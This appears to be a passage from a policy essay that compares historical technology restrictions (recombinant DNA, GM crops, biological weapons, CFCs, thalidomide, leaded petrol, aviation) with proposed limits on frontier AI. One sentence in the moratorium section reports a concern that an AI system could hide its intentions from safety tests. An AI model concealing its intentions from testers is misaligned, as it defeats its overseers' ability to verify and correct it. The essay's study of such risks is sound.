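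Any harm since April 2024 is easier to attribute than harm from the earlier delay, because a finished crop had a permit and lost it after two organisations went to court. Philippine regulators remain open to GM rice in general, and in April 2026 they approved another variety, with extra iron and zinc.

Supporters of the technology have also cultivated judges. In September 2025, while the Golden Rice case was before the Supreme Court, the pro-biotechnology organisation ISAAA and the seed company Bayer CropScience held a workshop for more than 100 judicial, academic and regulatory leaders. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) describes a second event a year later, held with the industry association CropLife Philippines, at which members of the judiciary visited a seed plant. Both sides in the Philippines are using expertise and access to reach a small number of officials, so the dispute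 there is closer to a contest between elite lobbies than anything that happened in Europe in 1999.

### Why the two cases teach different lessons

European governments restricted genetic engineering far more than biologists did. The biologists' 1974 letter stopped two types of experiment for seven months, and the rules that replaced it let most research continue. Europe kept nearly all GM crops out of its fields for more than 25 years, while importing GM crops grown elsewhere.

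A small group caused the American pause almost by itself. No government was preparing one, so without its letter the chance of a worldwide halt in 1974 was close to zero. In Europe, organised campaigners helped cause the block, but after BSE some governments might well have stopped approvals without them.

The harm done by the two restrictions differs even more. Nobody has measured the harm from delaying experiments for seven months, but Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976 and its shares doubled on their first day of trading in 1980, which suggests the pause did not cripple the field. Europe's block may have done modest harm at home and much more abroad, but the available studies do not settle the question.

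The biologists had almost no data at the time and admitted it. They asked for a delay that would end with a meeting, and the NIH wrote guidelines that it could amend as results came in, which it did within about two years. European ministers in 1999 could also say they knew too little, since farmers had been growing GM crops on a large scale for only three years and the public had just learned not to trust reassurances about food. That defence weakened with time. In 2010 the European Commission summarised 25 years of research it had funded, covering more than 130 projects, and found GM crops no riskier in themselves than conventionally bred ones, but most governments kept their restrictions.

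Part of the reason may be who bore the losses from each restriction. The biologists had given up their own experiments and wanted them back, so they had a strong incentive to check whether the danger was real. European shoppers had plenty of food and saw no loss from refusing GM crops, while the farmers and children abroad who might have benefited had no vote in Europe.

Campos sees parallels between the recombinant DNA controversy and the present one over AI. The 1974 pause is a fair precedent for a short, specific limit that developers accept voluntarily and that expires unless renewed. It is weaker evidence about whether such a limit would hold today, because AI companies are competing for very large sums and have no common funder to enforce it. The European case is a better warning about open-ended limits, which can stay in place after the evidence stops supporting them if the people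 who maintain them do not bear the losses they cause.

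## Restrictions now judged right, and dangers restricted too late

The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 were guarding against a harm that never appeared. Supporters of limits on AI prefer other precedents, such as the US decision to give up biological weapons in 1969 and the restrictions on gases that were destroying the ozone layer. They also point to leaded petrol, which stayed on sale for decades after it first killed people.

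### Meselson's access to the White House

Of the analogies in this debate, the American renunciation of biological weapons most closely matches elite lobbying. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped show how DNA copies itself, came across the weapons programme in 1963 as a summer adviser to the government's new arms control agency. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Meselson, then 94, recalled touring Fort Detrick, the army's laboratory in Maryland, and asking about a tall building with fake windows. A colonel told him that the army made anthrax spores there because they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

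Meselson built his case on that answer. He argued that the United States could afford expensive weapons and most countries couldn't, so it had nothing to gain from inventing a cheap one that anybody could copy. Officials could accept this argument out of national interest, whatever they thought about the morality of germ warfare.

Meselson's lobbying had little effect for several years. He wrote papers and called on officials and congressional staff. He also encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012). His friendship with Henry Kissinger helped most. Kissinger's office at Harvard was next to Meselson's laboratory, and the two often ate lunch in the same kitchen. Soon after Richard Nixon chose Kissinger as national security adviser, they met by chance at Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should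 do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers.

On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced all biological weapons, including those that only incapacitate. That left the question of toxins, poisons that living things produce but chemists can often make too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them, the State Department wanted to give them all up, and Kissinger suggested banning only those made by organisms. In his paper, Meselson argued for a complete ban. He built a section on the president's credibility around a newspaper editorial's question of how Nixon could renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism. Nixon banned every toxin in February 1970, and Kissinger later told Meselson that only this section had mattered to him.

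The Meselson Archive's *Nixon Decisions 1969-1970* lists the unpublished papers written for Kissinger, which are good evidence of Meselson's access. The evidence of his influence is weaker, and for the toxin decision it rests largely on a remark by Kissinger that Meselson recalled half a century later. The main decision had other causes as well. Congress was angry that thousands of sheep had died in 1968 near an army nerve gas test site in Utah, and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had himself asked for a review of the weapons. Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan's 2009 case study of Nixon's decision gives the official review more weight than Meselson does. Without Meselson, Nixon would quite possibly have given up germ weapons but kept some toxins.

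The country gave up less than it might seem. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* describes the programme as having just reached fruition after 25 years, and the army needed about three years to destroy its stockpile. But Meselson recalled that the armed services had never much wanted the weapons, because planners could not tell how many aircraft an attack would need. They could estimate this for tularaemia, because the army had infected hundreds of Seventh-day Adventist volunteers with it, but as far as he knew the air force still did not buy the weapon. The United States also kept its nuclear arsenal and its research on defences against germs.

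Tests had shown that the biological agents could infect people, but the spread of cheap weapons to many countries was still a prediction.

### The treaty and the Soviet violation

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson found that explanation plausible for years, but in the 1990s he led the investigation that traced the deaths to the military site.

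Lobbying also helped to keep inspections out of the treaty. Meselson took part in later talks on adding them, and said that the American drug manufacturers' association opposed factory visits because it assumed they would hurt the industry. He eventually asked the head of the drug company Merck, who said he would have welcomed inspections. By then the United States had left the talks and they had collapsed.

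American restraint therefore did not lead the Soviet Union to hold back, yet people still judge Nixon's decision right. The United States could safely tolerate Soviet cheating because its nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. A country that stopped developing frontier AI while a rival secretly continued might have no comparable deterrent. This case gives anyone who expects AI to decide wars a reason to insist on inspections before agreeing to a limit.

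### CFCs: acting on a prediction

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they are neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. Chlorine (Cl) attacks ozone (O₃), the gas that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, in two steps:

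Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged, so it can go on to destroy thousands more ozone molecules.

Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. DuPont, which had more than half of American CFC production capacity, asked Congress to wait two or three years for research. It said that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 people. It also promised to stop production if credible research showed a threat to health or the environment.

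*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how shoppers and manufacturers moved faster than Congress. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would take CFCs out of its sprays, and others followed. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and federal agencies phased out nearly all of them in the late 1970s. This first restriction rested on a theory, but consumers lost little because manufacturers could use other propellants or a simple pump.

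The theory then began to look weaker. In 1982 and 1983, the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from about 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. In 1984, someone could reasonably have called the spray-can bans a false alarm.

In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. No model had predicted a loss that large or that fast, and at first scientists disagreed about whether chlorine was responsible. The models had left out reactions on the surface of icy clouds, which form in the extreme cold over the South Pole.

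### Why DuPont changed its position

In September 1986 DuPont issued a position statement supporting an international limit. The company still maintained that measurements showed no lasting change in total global ozone over 20 years, and that current emissions posed no immediate danger. But its own scientists had found that continued growth in production would cause significant ozone loss. Since nobody could name a safe rate of growth, DuPont called it "prudent" to limit emissions while research continued.

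Maxwell and Briscoe think money mattered at least as much. The spray-can bans had left American factories with too much capacity, and the inflation-adjusted price of CFCs had not risen for more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and few other companies could make them. But nobody would pay that price while CFCs remained legal. DuPont also wanted the limit to cover its competitors, because the American bans had cost US producers an estimated 20 per cent of the world market while European firms kept selling CFCs for sprays.

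In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. It froze CFC production at the 1986 level, then required a 20 per cent cut by mid-1994 and another 30 per cent by mid-1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. Just after the signing, research aircraft over Antarctica gathered firm evidence that chlorine was causing the ozone hole. In March 1988 an expert panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere too, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Glas, in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, wrote that the company changed its position because of the available science. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that the 1988 announcement only sped up a move DuPont had begun two years earlier for commercial reasons.

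### How substitutes made agreement easier

DuPont had identified the leading CFC substitute, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. In 1986 the company thought it could supply alternatives in about five years if it had a reason to. In 1988 its officials still expected the most important ones to take at least five years, the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported. DuPont had lacked a market for the substitutes until the treaty created one.

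Users could also absorb the higher price, because the gas was a tiny part of what they sold. Suppose a $500 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFCs and the substitute costs seven times as much. The refrigerator's price then rises by:

($2 × 7 − $2) / $500 = 2.4 per cent

These figures are invented, but they show why refrigerator makers had little reason to fight the treaty. Some users, such as electronics firms, did even better. They had cleaned circuit boards with a CFC, but they switched to water-based cleaning or found they could skip the cleaning. That destroyed the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business.

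Poorer countries had used few CFCs and objected to paying for a problem they had not caused. In 1990 richer countries agreed to set up a fund to help them, which made it possible to plan a complete phase-out.

The AI equivalent of a CFC substitute would be a narrower system that can do most of the profitable tasks without the abilities people fear. A developer with a lead in such systems would have a commercial reason to support limits on more general ones. Without such a substitute, a limit on frontier AI would go against the whole industry's interests, an obstacle the ozone treaty never had to overcome.

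### What the ozone treaty saved

Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, compared the ozone treaty with the 1997 agreement on greenhouse gases, which the United States never ratified. Climate treaties are often described as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every country gains if all of them cut emissions but each does better by leaving the cuts to others. Sunstein argued that the United States did not face this dilemma over CFCs, because its own cuts were worth making whatever anybody else did:

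benefit to the US of its own cuts > cost of those cuts

Official estimates from the 1980s put that benefit at about $1.4 trillion and the cost at about $21 billion. The estimated benefit to Americans rose to about $3.6 trillion if every country took part. Most of this was the value assigned to preventing skin cancer deaths, many of them among people not yet born.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has since estimated the health benefits with a model that combines satellite measurements of ozone, projected emissions and population data (EPA). *Estimation of Skin and Ocular Damage Avoided in the United States* uses this model to compare the treaty with a world that had no controls. The results cover people born in the United States between 1890 and 2100, and UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research, gives separate figures for the original treaty:

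| | Skin cancers prevented | Skin cancer deaths prevented | Cataracts prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1987 treaty | 223 million | 1.0 million | 30 million |
| Treaty as later strengthened | 443 million | 2.3 million | 63 million |

Later amendments to the Montreal Protocol account for more than half of the deaths it prevented, and governments adopted them after the evidence had become much stronger. The original 1987 version would have let the ozone layer keep thinning.

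The totals depend heavily on what would have happened otherwise. An older summary of worldwide benefits, kept by Iowa State University, put the number of skin cancers prevented between 1987 and 2060 at about 21 million, less than a twentieth of the later figure for the United States alone. The later figure covers a longer period, which probably explains much of the difference, since the worst ozone losses would have come late in the century. A world with no controls would also have been unlikely. Shoppers had abandoned CFC sprays before any national law required it, and governments would surely have acted as skin cancer rates climbed.

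The case for the Montreal Protocol does not depend on the largest estimates of its benefits. A 1997 Canadian government study estimated the treaty's worldwide cost up to 2060 at about $235 billion and its benefits to fisheries, farming and materials at about $459 billion, excluding health benefits.

The treaty has ended 99 per cent of the world's production of ozone-destroying chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). The chemicals last for decades, so the ozone layer is recovering slowly. Unusual weather made the 2026 Antarctic hole the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. At its widest it covered 10.5 million square miles, and it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine had been at its 2000 level (NOAA 2026).

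### One reviewer and a sleeping pill

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It caused severe malformations, most visibly missing or shortened limbs, in roughly 10,000 children.

An American company, Merrell, applied to sell the drug in September 1960. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the month before. The FDA then had 60 days to object before an applicant could start selling. Kelsey found the safety data inadequate and returned the application as incomplete several times, which restarted the 60 days each time. In early 1961 she read a British doctor's letter linking the drug to nerve damage and asked Merrell to show that it was safe in pregnancy. The company contacted her and her superiors about 50 times to press for approval. German doctors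 identified the malformations in November 1961, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March.

West Germany had about 5,000 affected births in a population of 55 million. At the same rate, the United States would have had:

5,000 × 180 million / 55 million ≈ 16,000

That figure overestimates what Kelsey prevented, because Germans could buy the drug without a prescription for much of the time and American sales would have started three years later. The true number was probably in the thousands. Even without approval, Merrell had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for supposed trials, and at least 17 American children were born with the malformations.

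Kelsey first refused the drug because the company could not show it was safe, which was enough under a rule that required proof from the seller. She had not predicted the harm to unborn children. Patients gave up very little, since other sedatives were available. All the lobbying came from the company that wanted approval, so the case supports giving regulators the power to refuse approval more than it supports outsiders who lobby for new limits.

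Congress responded in 1962 with a law that also required companies to prove that a drug works. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that this law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and had cost patients more than it saved them. Other economists disputed how much of the fall the law had caused. People can still praise Kelsey's decision without defending every rule that followed from it. The FDA approved thalidomide, under strict controls, for a complication of leprosy in 1998 and for a blood cancer in 2006.

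### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. People had known since antiquity that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers died at a New Jersey refinery where Standard Oil was making the additive, and dozens more fell ill. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol, and its producers suspended sales.

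The Surgeon General called a conference on leaded gasoline in May 1925. Industry representatives argued that the workers' deaths were a problem of factory safety, and that nobody had shown any harm from exhaust. Alice Hamilton, a leading expert on industrial poisons, warned against spreading lead through city streets. A committee studied about 250 drivers and garage workers for several months and in 1926 found no good grounds for a ban. It asked the government to keep investigating, but the government did not. For the next four decades, most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, a scientist paid by the industry. He maintained that the body could cope with small amounts of lead, and that critics had to prove otherwise.

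Lead is a clear case of elite lobbying to prevent a restriction. It was known to be poisonous at high doses but only suspected of harm at low ones, and industry controlled the research money that might have settled the question. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies, which undermined the idea that their exposure was normal.

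A business interest again helped bring in limits on lead in petrol. Lead ruins catalytic converters, which clean exhaust, and General Motors had decided to fit them to its cars. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol, and the makers of the lead additive sued. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 1976 by five votes to four, ruling that the agency could act on a significant risk without first proving actual harm. Between 1976 and 1980 the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent, closely following the fall in petrol lead. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

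McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated the damage in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*. They took levels of lead in young children's blood from national surveys, which began in 1976, and used records of petrol lead to infer the levels for earlier years, back to 1940. They then converted each level into lost IQ points with a curve from studies that had followed children as they grew up, and added up the results:

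total loss = sum over birth years of (number of people × average IQ loss)

Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, or about 2.6 each. People born in the late 1960s had lost almost six points on average.

IQ falls most steeply at low levels of lead exposure. In the best-known pooled study, published by Bruce Lanphear and colleagues in 2005, a rise from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre of blood was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points, and the next 10 micrograms with a further 1.9. Small exposures across a whole population therefore account for much of the total loss. Blood tests cannot identify the source of the lead, so the total includes losses due to paint and pipes, and an earlier petrol ban would have prevented only part of it. That part would still have been very large compared with the benefit of the additive. Refiners had other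 ways to prevent knocking, and in 1985 the EPA estimated that the benefits of removing most of the remaining lead from petrol were more than ten times the cost.

### Frontier AI as an aircraft

These cases are famous partly because the danger turned out to be real, so they cannot show how often such fears are justified. Estimating that requires counting false alarms across many cases. In all of these cases, people also gave up fairly little, because they had something else to use. Limits on frontier AI could make people give up far more. Comparing AI with aircraft is attractive for that reason, since governments restrict aircraft heavily and people still fly.

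Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI now resembles cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. Under his proposal, models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to pass tests by a qualified third party. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

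This is a licence for each product, much closer to what Kelsey did than to a moratorium. A developer could keep training larger models and release every one that passed. The comparison with aviation gives little support to stopping superintelligence altogether, because aviation regulators have never banned faster or larger aircraft as such. Amodei also has an interest in the outcome, as DuPont did, since a large developer can afford tests that might keep smaller rivals out. That is a reason to check the details of his proposal, though DuPont was right about ozone despite its profits.

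By Amodei's account, only some of the dangers have been demonstrated. He treats the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from his company, Anthropic, as proof of the risk to computer security, but writes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI autonomy may not be far behind. He thinks rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most important risks. Anthropic found that under a fixed list of safety requirements, those that matter very little can take 95 per cent of the effort.

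Aviation regulators had much more to work with. When Congress passed the first federal law on aircraft safety in 1926, aeroplanes had been crashing for two decades, and the industry itself wanted rules because frightened customers stayed away. Engineers could later give safety a number. For large airliners, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be so unlikely that it is expected about once in a billion flying hours. If a fleet flies 10 million hours a year, the expected number of crashes from one such fault is:

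10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 0.01 a year, or one in a century

No test flight could confirm a rate that low. Engineers calculate it from the known failure rates of parts and from how the parts depend on one another. Nobody can yet do this for an AI model, so a tester has to rely mostly on trials. If a model passes n independent trials without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. After 1,000 clean trials, the rate could still be 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. This bound also assumes that the model behaves in use as it does in tests.

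Aircraft certification has failed even with these advantages. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, let Boeing's own employees do much of the 737 MAX's certification work, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators then grounded the whole fleet for 20 months while Boeing changed the design. This was possible because airlines could keep the aircraft parked, but a developer cannot recall the copies of an AI model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make the model work.

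Aviation became safe largely because investigators studied each crash and regulators changed the rules afterwards. That method works for dangers that kill hundreds of people at a time. Amodei accepts that the most powerful AI systems may come to look more like nuclear materials that could be made into weapons, which threaten all of humanity. He also accepts that these systems might then need stricter measures than he proposes. Regulators would have to get the rules for a danger of that size right before the first accident.

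## What collections of cases show, and how long moratoriums last

To count fairly how often restrictions prove to be mistakes, researchers need to choose cases by a rule that ignores how they turned out. Katja Grace, Matthijs Maas, Charlie Harrison and the research group AI Impacts have all collected cases to find out whether anyone could slow AI down. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected supposed false alarms to find out how many really were false. None of them chose cases by such a rule, so their collections are better for testing sweeping claims than for estimating how often restrictions are mistakes.

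### Valuable technologies that people held back

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists about ten kinds of technology. Grace guessed that each had substantial economic value and that worries about safety or ethics had drastically slowed it. The list was a reply to many people who worry about AI but assume that deliberately slowing a technology would be radical and unprecedented. It includes nuclear energy, fracking, human cloning, geoengineering, new recreational drugs and a great deal of medical research. For example, the FDA banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year.

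Grace also describes a delay that no regulator caused. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, while bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Since a valuable technology can go undeveloped for a decade with no rule against it, slow progress under a strict rule doesn't by itself show that the rule caused the delay.

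AI Impacts, where Grace works, went on to study such cases in more depth. It looked for "resisted technological temptations", in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to other people. Researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching written work, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* (2023). By October 2023 they had investigated three and listed eleven more as plausible. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* (2023) estimates what was at stake in the three:

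- Geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.
- Nuclear power, in the countries that resisted it, could have been worth $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
- Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, could have saved $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives during the Covid-19 pandemic.

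These figures are very rough. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a 2023 summary of the same three studies, puts the nuclear loss at up to tens of billions of dollars a year and the lives lost because challenge trials weren't run at "many thousands". It also attributes a tenfold rise in the cost of building American reactors to safety oversight, a far larger effect than the detailed cost studies support.

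The summary does give a good reason to expect regulators to be too cautious. People blame them for approving something that goes wrong, but give them little credit for approving something that goes well and hardly notice when they block something good. Its main doubt is how much temptation there was to resist. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would have been cleaner air, which no company could have charged people for, so a firm that passed up that benefit was not resisting much.

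Maas, a legal scholar, gathered a longer and stranger list. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Maas called the work an initial primer and warned that many cases needed further study. In several of them, governments gave up a technology because of its cost or infighting among officials rather than caution.

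One of Maas's entries, nuclear weapons programmes, can be expressed as a rate because the total number of cases is roughly known. Governments have started or considered between 31 and 38 programmes, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so 22 to 29 of the programmes (71 to 76 per cent) left no lasting arsenal. Few people regret this, but the figure is useful as a base rate for AI only to someone who already thinks that AI resembles a weapon.

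### Protest and two cancelled experiments

Harrison asked a narrower question, which was how much protest had contributed to past restrictions. The answers, in percentage points, are estimates of how much protest raised the probability of each outcome:

| Outcome | Contribution of protest |
|---|---|
| Stricter British climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of the SCoPEx geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
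| European block on GM crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's turn towards nuclear arms control, 1980s | 20–40 |
| German nuclear phase-out, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| Cancellation of the SPICE geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons programme, 1960s | 1–15 |
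| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

The reader's correction to Harrison's first formula changes such numbers a lot. Suppose a ban happened, and its chance had been 40 per cent without protest and 60 per cent with it. Under the first formula, the effect of protest would be 100 − 40 = 60 percentage points, because the ban happened. Under the corrected formula, it would be 60 − 40 = 20.

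Harrison reports spending only two to five hours on each case and having taken part in AI protests. The estimates are one person's quick judgments, so the order of the rows is more informative than the numbers. Harrison also looked only at technologies that had met organised opposition, and mostly at cases where the opponents won something, so the table cannot show how often protest works.

The two geoengineering experiments are the newest material in the collection. Both concerned the idea of cooling the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Harvard researchers planned one of them, SCoPEx, from 2017, and in 2021 they wanted to fly a balloon over northern Sweden to test their equipment without releasing any particles. That February, Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of the region, published a letter demanding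 that Harvard cancel the project. They cited catastrophic risks and moral hazard, the danger that a promised remedy would weaken efforts to cut emissions. About a month later, an advisory committee at Harvard put the flight on hold. It never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

SPICE, a British project, planned to test a balloon and hose. Its researchers announced the test in September 2011 and postponed it later that month. More than 50 organisations eventually signed a letter against it, and the team cancelled the test in 2012. But the lead scientist said the reason for cancelling was a conflict of interest, because several of the project's engineers had applied for a patent on a similar balloon. Harrison therefore credits the protests with much less influence over SPICE than over SCoPEx.

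SCoPEx is closer to elite lobbying than most of Harrison's cases are, because a few organisations persuaded one committee. Whether people will regret the result depends on steps that nobody has taken. AI Impacts values geoengineering in trillions of dollars, but the committee stopped an equipment test, and cooling the planet would have required many further decisions. Opponents objected that nobody had shown the method to be safe, but stopping the experiments made that objection harder to resolve, because they were meant to help find out whether the method was safe.

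### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The most systematic collection comes from health and environmental regulation. Critics of precaution often warn that it will produce many false alarms. Hansen and Tickner tested this in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, by collecting cases that critics had called false alarms. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts from industry, universities and campaign groups, and found 88 cases. The original analysis appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

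To count as a genuine false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. A regulator had to have acted against a suspected risk, and later science had to show with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the activity did not pose that risk. The researchers relied on international scientific reviews where these existed, then on national ones, then on journal articles. They sorted the cases like this:

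| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Genetically modified organisms |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| One risk traded against another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between", but their table also supports less reassuring readings. Four of the 88 cases are false alarms, or 4.5 per cent, but that share assumes that no unsettled case is a false alarm. Of the 32 regulated cases they classed as either a real risk or a false alarm, four are false alarms, or 12.5 per cent. If all the cases on which the jury is still out turned out to be false alarms, the share of the 88 would be 41 per cent.

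The four accepted cases are also an odd group, and two of them did not restrict a technology. Those two are the US decision in 1976 to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and a decision in 1971 to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. In the other two, regulators required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, by a mechanism that does not seem to matter in humans, and were slow to permit food irradiation. The vaccination programme did the most harm of the four, reaching 40 million people and causing some deaths.

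Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but objected to the criteria. According to Cox, the researchers called some risks real although nobody had demonstrated harm, for example when a company had contaminated its own product, when no safe level of exposure was known, or when regulators had deliberately assumed the worst. Such criteria can make a non-existent risk look real, which would explain why the researchers found so few false alarms. The full list partly supports Cox, because it counts the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk. Hansen and Tickner grant that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but stand by their main finding.

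For AI policy, a bigger problem is that the study examines whether a risk existed, not whether the restriction did more good than harm. It counts the pesticide DDT as a real risk, yet DDT's defenders mainly complain that restricting it caused deaths by letting malaria spread. Nuclear power does not qualify because opponents also worried about waste and cost, and because the American moratorium was only de facto. Those are fair reasons to say that fear of accidents was not the only reason for opposition, but they do not show that closing a working reactor and burning coal was wise.

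The list of 88 is also a list of accusations, so it leaves out most restrictions, which nobody complained about. It largely supports the claim that critics of regulation often pick bad examples, but it can't be used to estimate what share of all restrictions were mistakes.

### When temporary means permanent

How much people regret a restriction depends partly on how long it lasts. Some of the limits now proposed for AI are short. *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes that the United States and China pause frontier AI research for a couple of years, Semafor reported in July 2026. The plan comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo.

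Matthew Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that a pause meant to be short might never end. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would impose legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable expiry date. Legislators might intend this from the start, extend a temporary pause (as happened with Germany's reactors), or write rules so strict that they amount to a ban.

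Barnett gave several reasons to expect extensions. Many researchers fear that an AI system could hide its intentions, so no test could strictly prove it safe. A government that required such proof might wait for decades. Chips would also keep improving during a pause, so lifting it could cause a sudden jump in what AI can do, and the longer the pause lasted, the more alarming that jump would look. People with other motives, such as protecting jobs, could also take over a pause meant to be brief.

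The record of past moratoriums is mixed. The table includes most of Barnett's examples:

| Moratorium | Start | Stated term | End | Reason for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types of recombinant DNA experiment | July 1974 | Until an international meeting | February 1975 | The meeting agreed on graded safety rules |
| Approval of new GM crops in the EU | June 1999 | Until the EU had new rules on labelling and tracing | May 2004 | The rules were in place, and other countries had brought a trade complaint |
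| Germany's oldest reactors | March 2011 | Three months | None | Parliament made the closures permanent that summer |
| US funding of research that could make certain viruses more dangerous | October 2014 | Until a review led to a new policy | December 2017 | The government adopted a system for vetting projects |
| Cloning of human beings in California | January 1998 | Five years | None | Legislators made the ban permanent in 2002 |
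| Nuclear tests by the US, Britain and the Soviet Union | Late 1958 | One year at first, for the US and Britain | September 1961 | The Soviet Union resumed testing |

Several of these endings were less final than they look. After the EU resumed approvals, what its farmers planted changed little. In May 2025 a presidential order again suspended American funding for the riskiest virus research, pending a new policy.

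Barnett lists the nuclear test moratorium among those that became indefinite bans, because a 1963 treaty prohibited tests above ground. But the moratorium had collapsed two years earlier, and both superpowers had resumed testing. Governments negotiated the treaty separately, and it allowed underground tests.

None of the three moratoriums in the table with a set expiry date ended on time. Two became permanent, and governments extended the third until one of them broke it. The three that were meant to last until a particular event all ended after it took place. Six hand-picked cases prove very little, but there is a plausible explanation. A date can arrive before anyone has done the work that would justify lifting the restriction, and extending it is then the safe choice for a politician. A meeting or review, by contrast, produces rules that can replace the restriction.

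None of those three events required anybody to prove that the technology was safe. The biologists had to hold a conference, the EU had to pass labelling rules, and American officials had to design a vetting process. A pause on AI would be similar if it ended when a government had set up a working system of tests and inspections. But Barnett's warning applies fully to a pause that lasts until developers can prove their systems harmless.

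### Hanson's claim about committees

Robin Hanson, an economist who has long written about the future of AI, goes further than Barnett. In 2026 Hanson argued on the blog Overcoming Bias that opponents have often blocked big changes in a region for a time, and that this has on average gone badly for the region. Outside forces have sometimes ended such blocks. But Hanson said we have not seen a committee with the power to wait until a change looks good and then allow it. Hanson wrote that such bodies have "typically just blocked change indefinitely".

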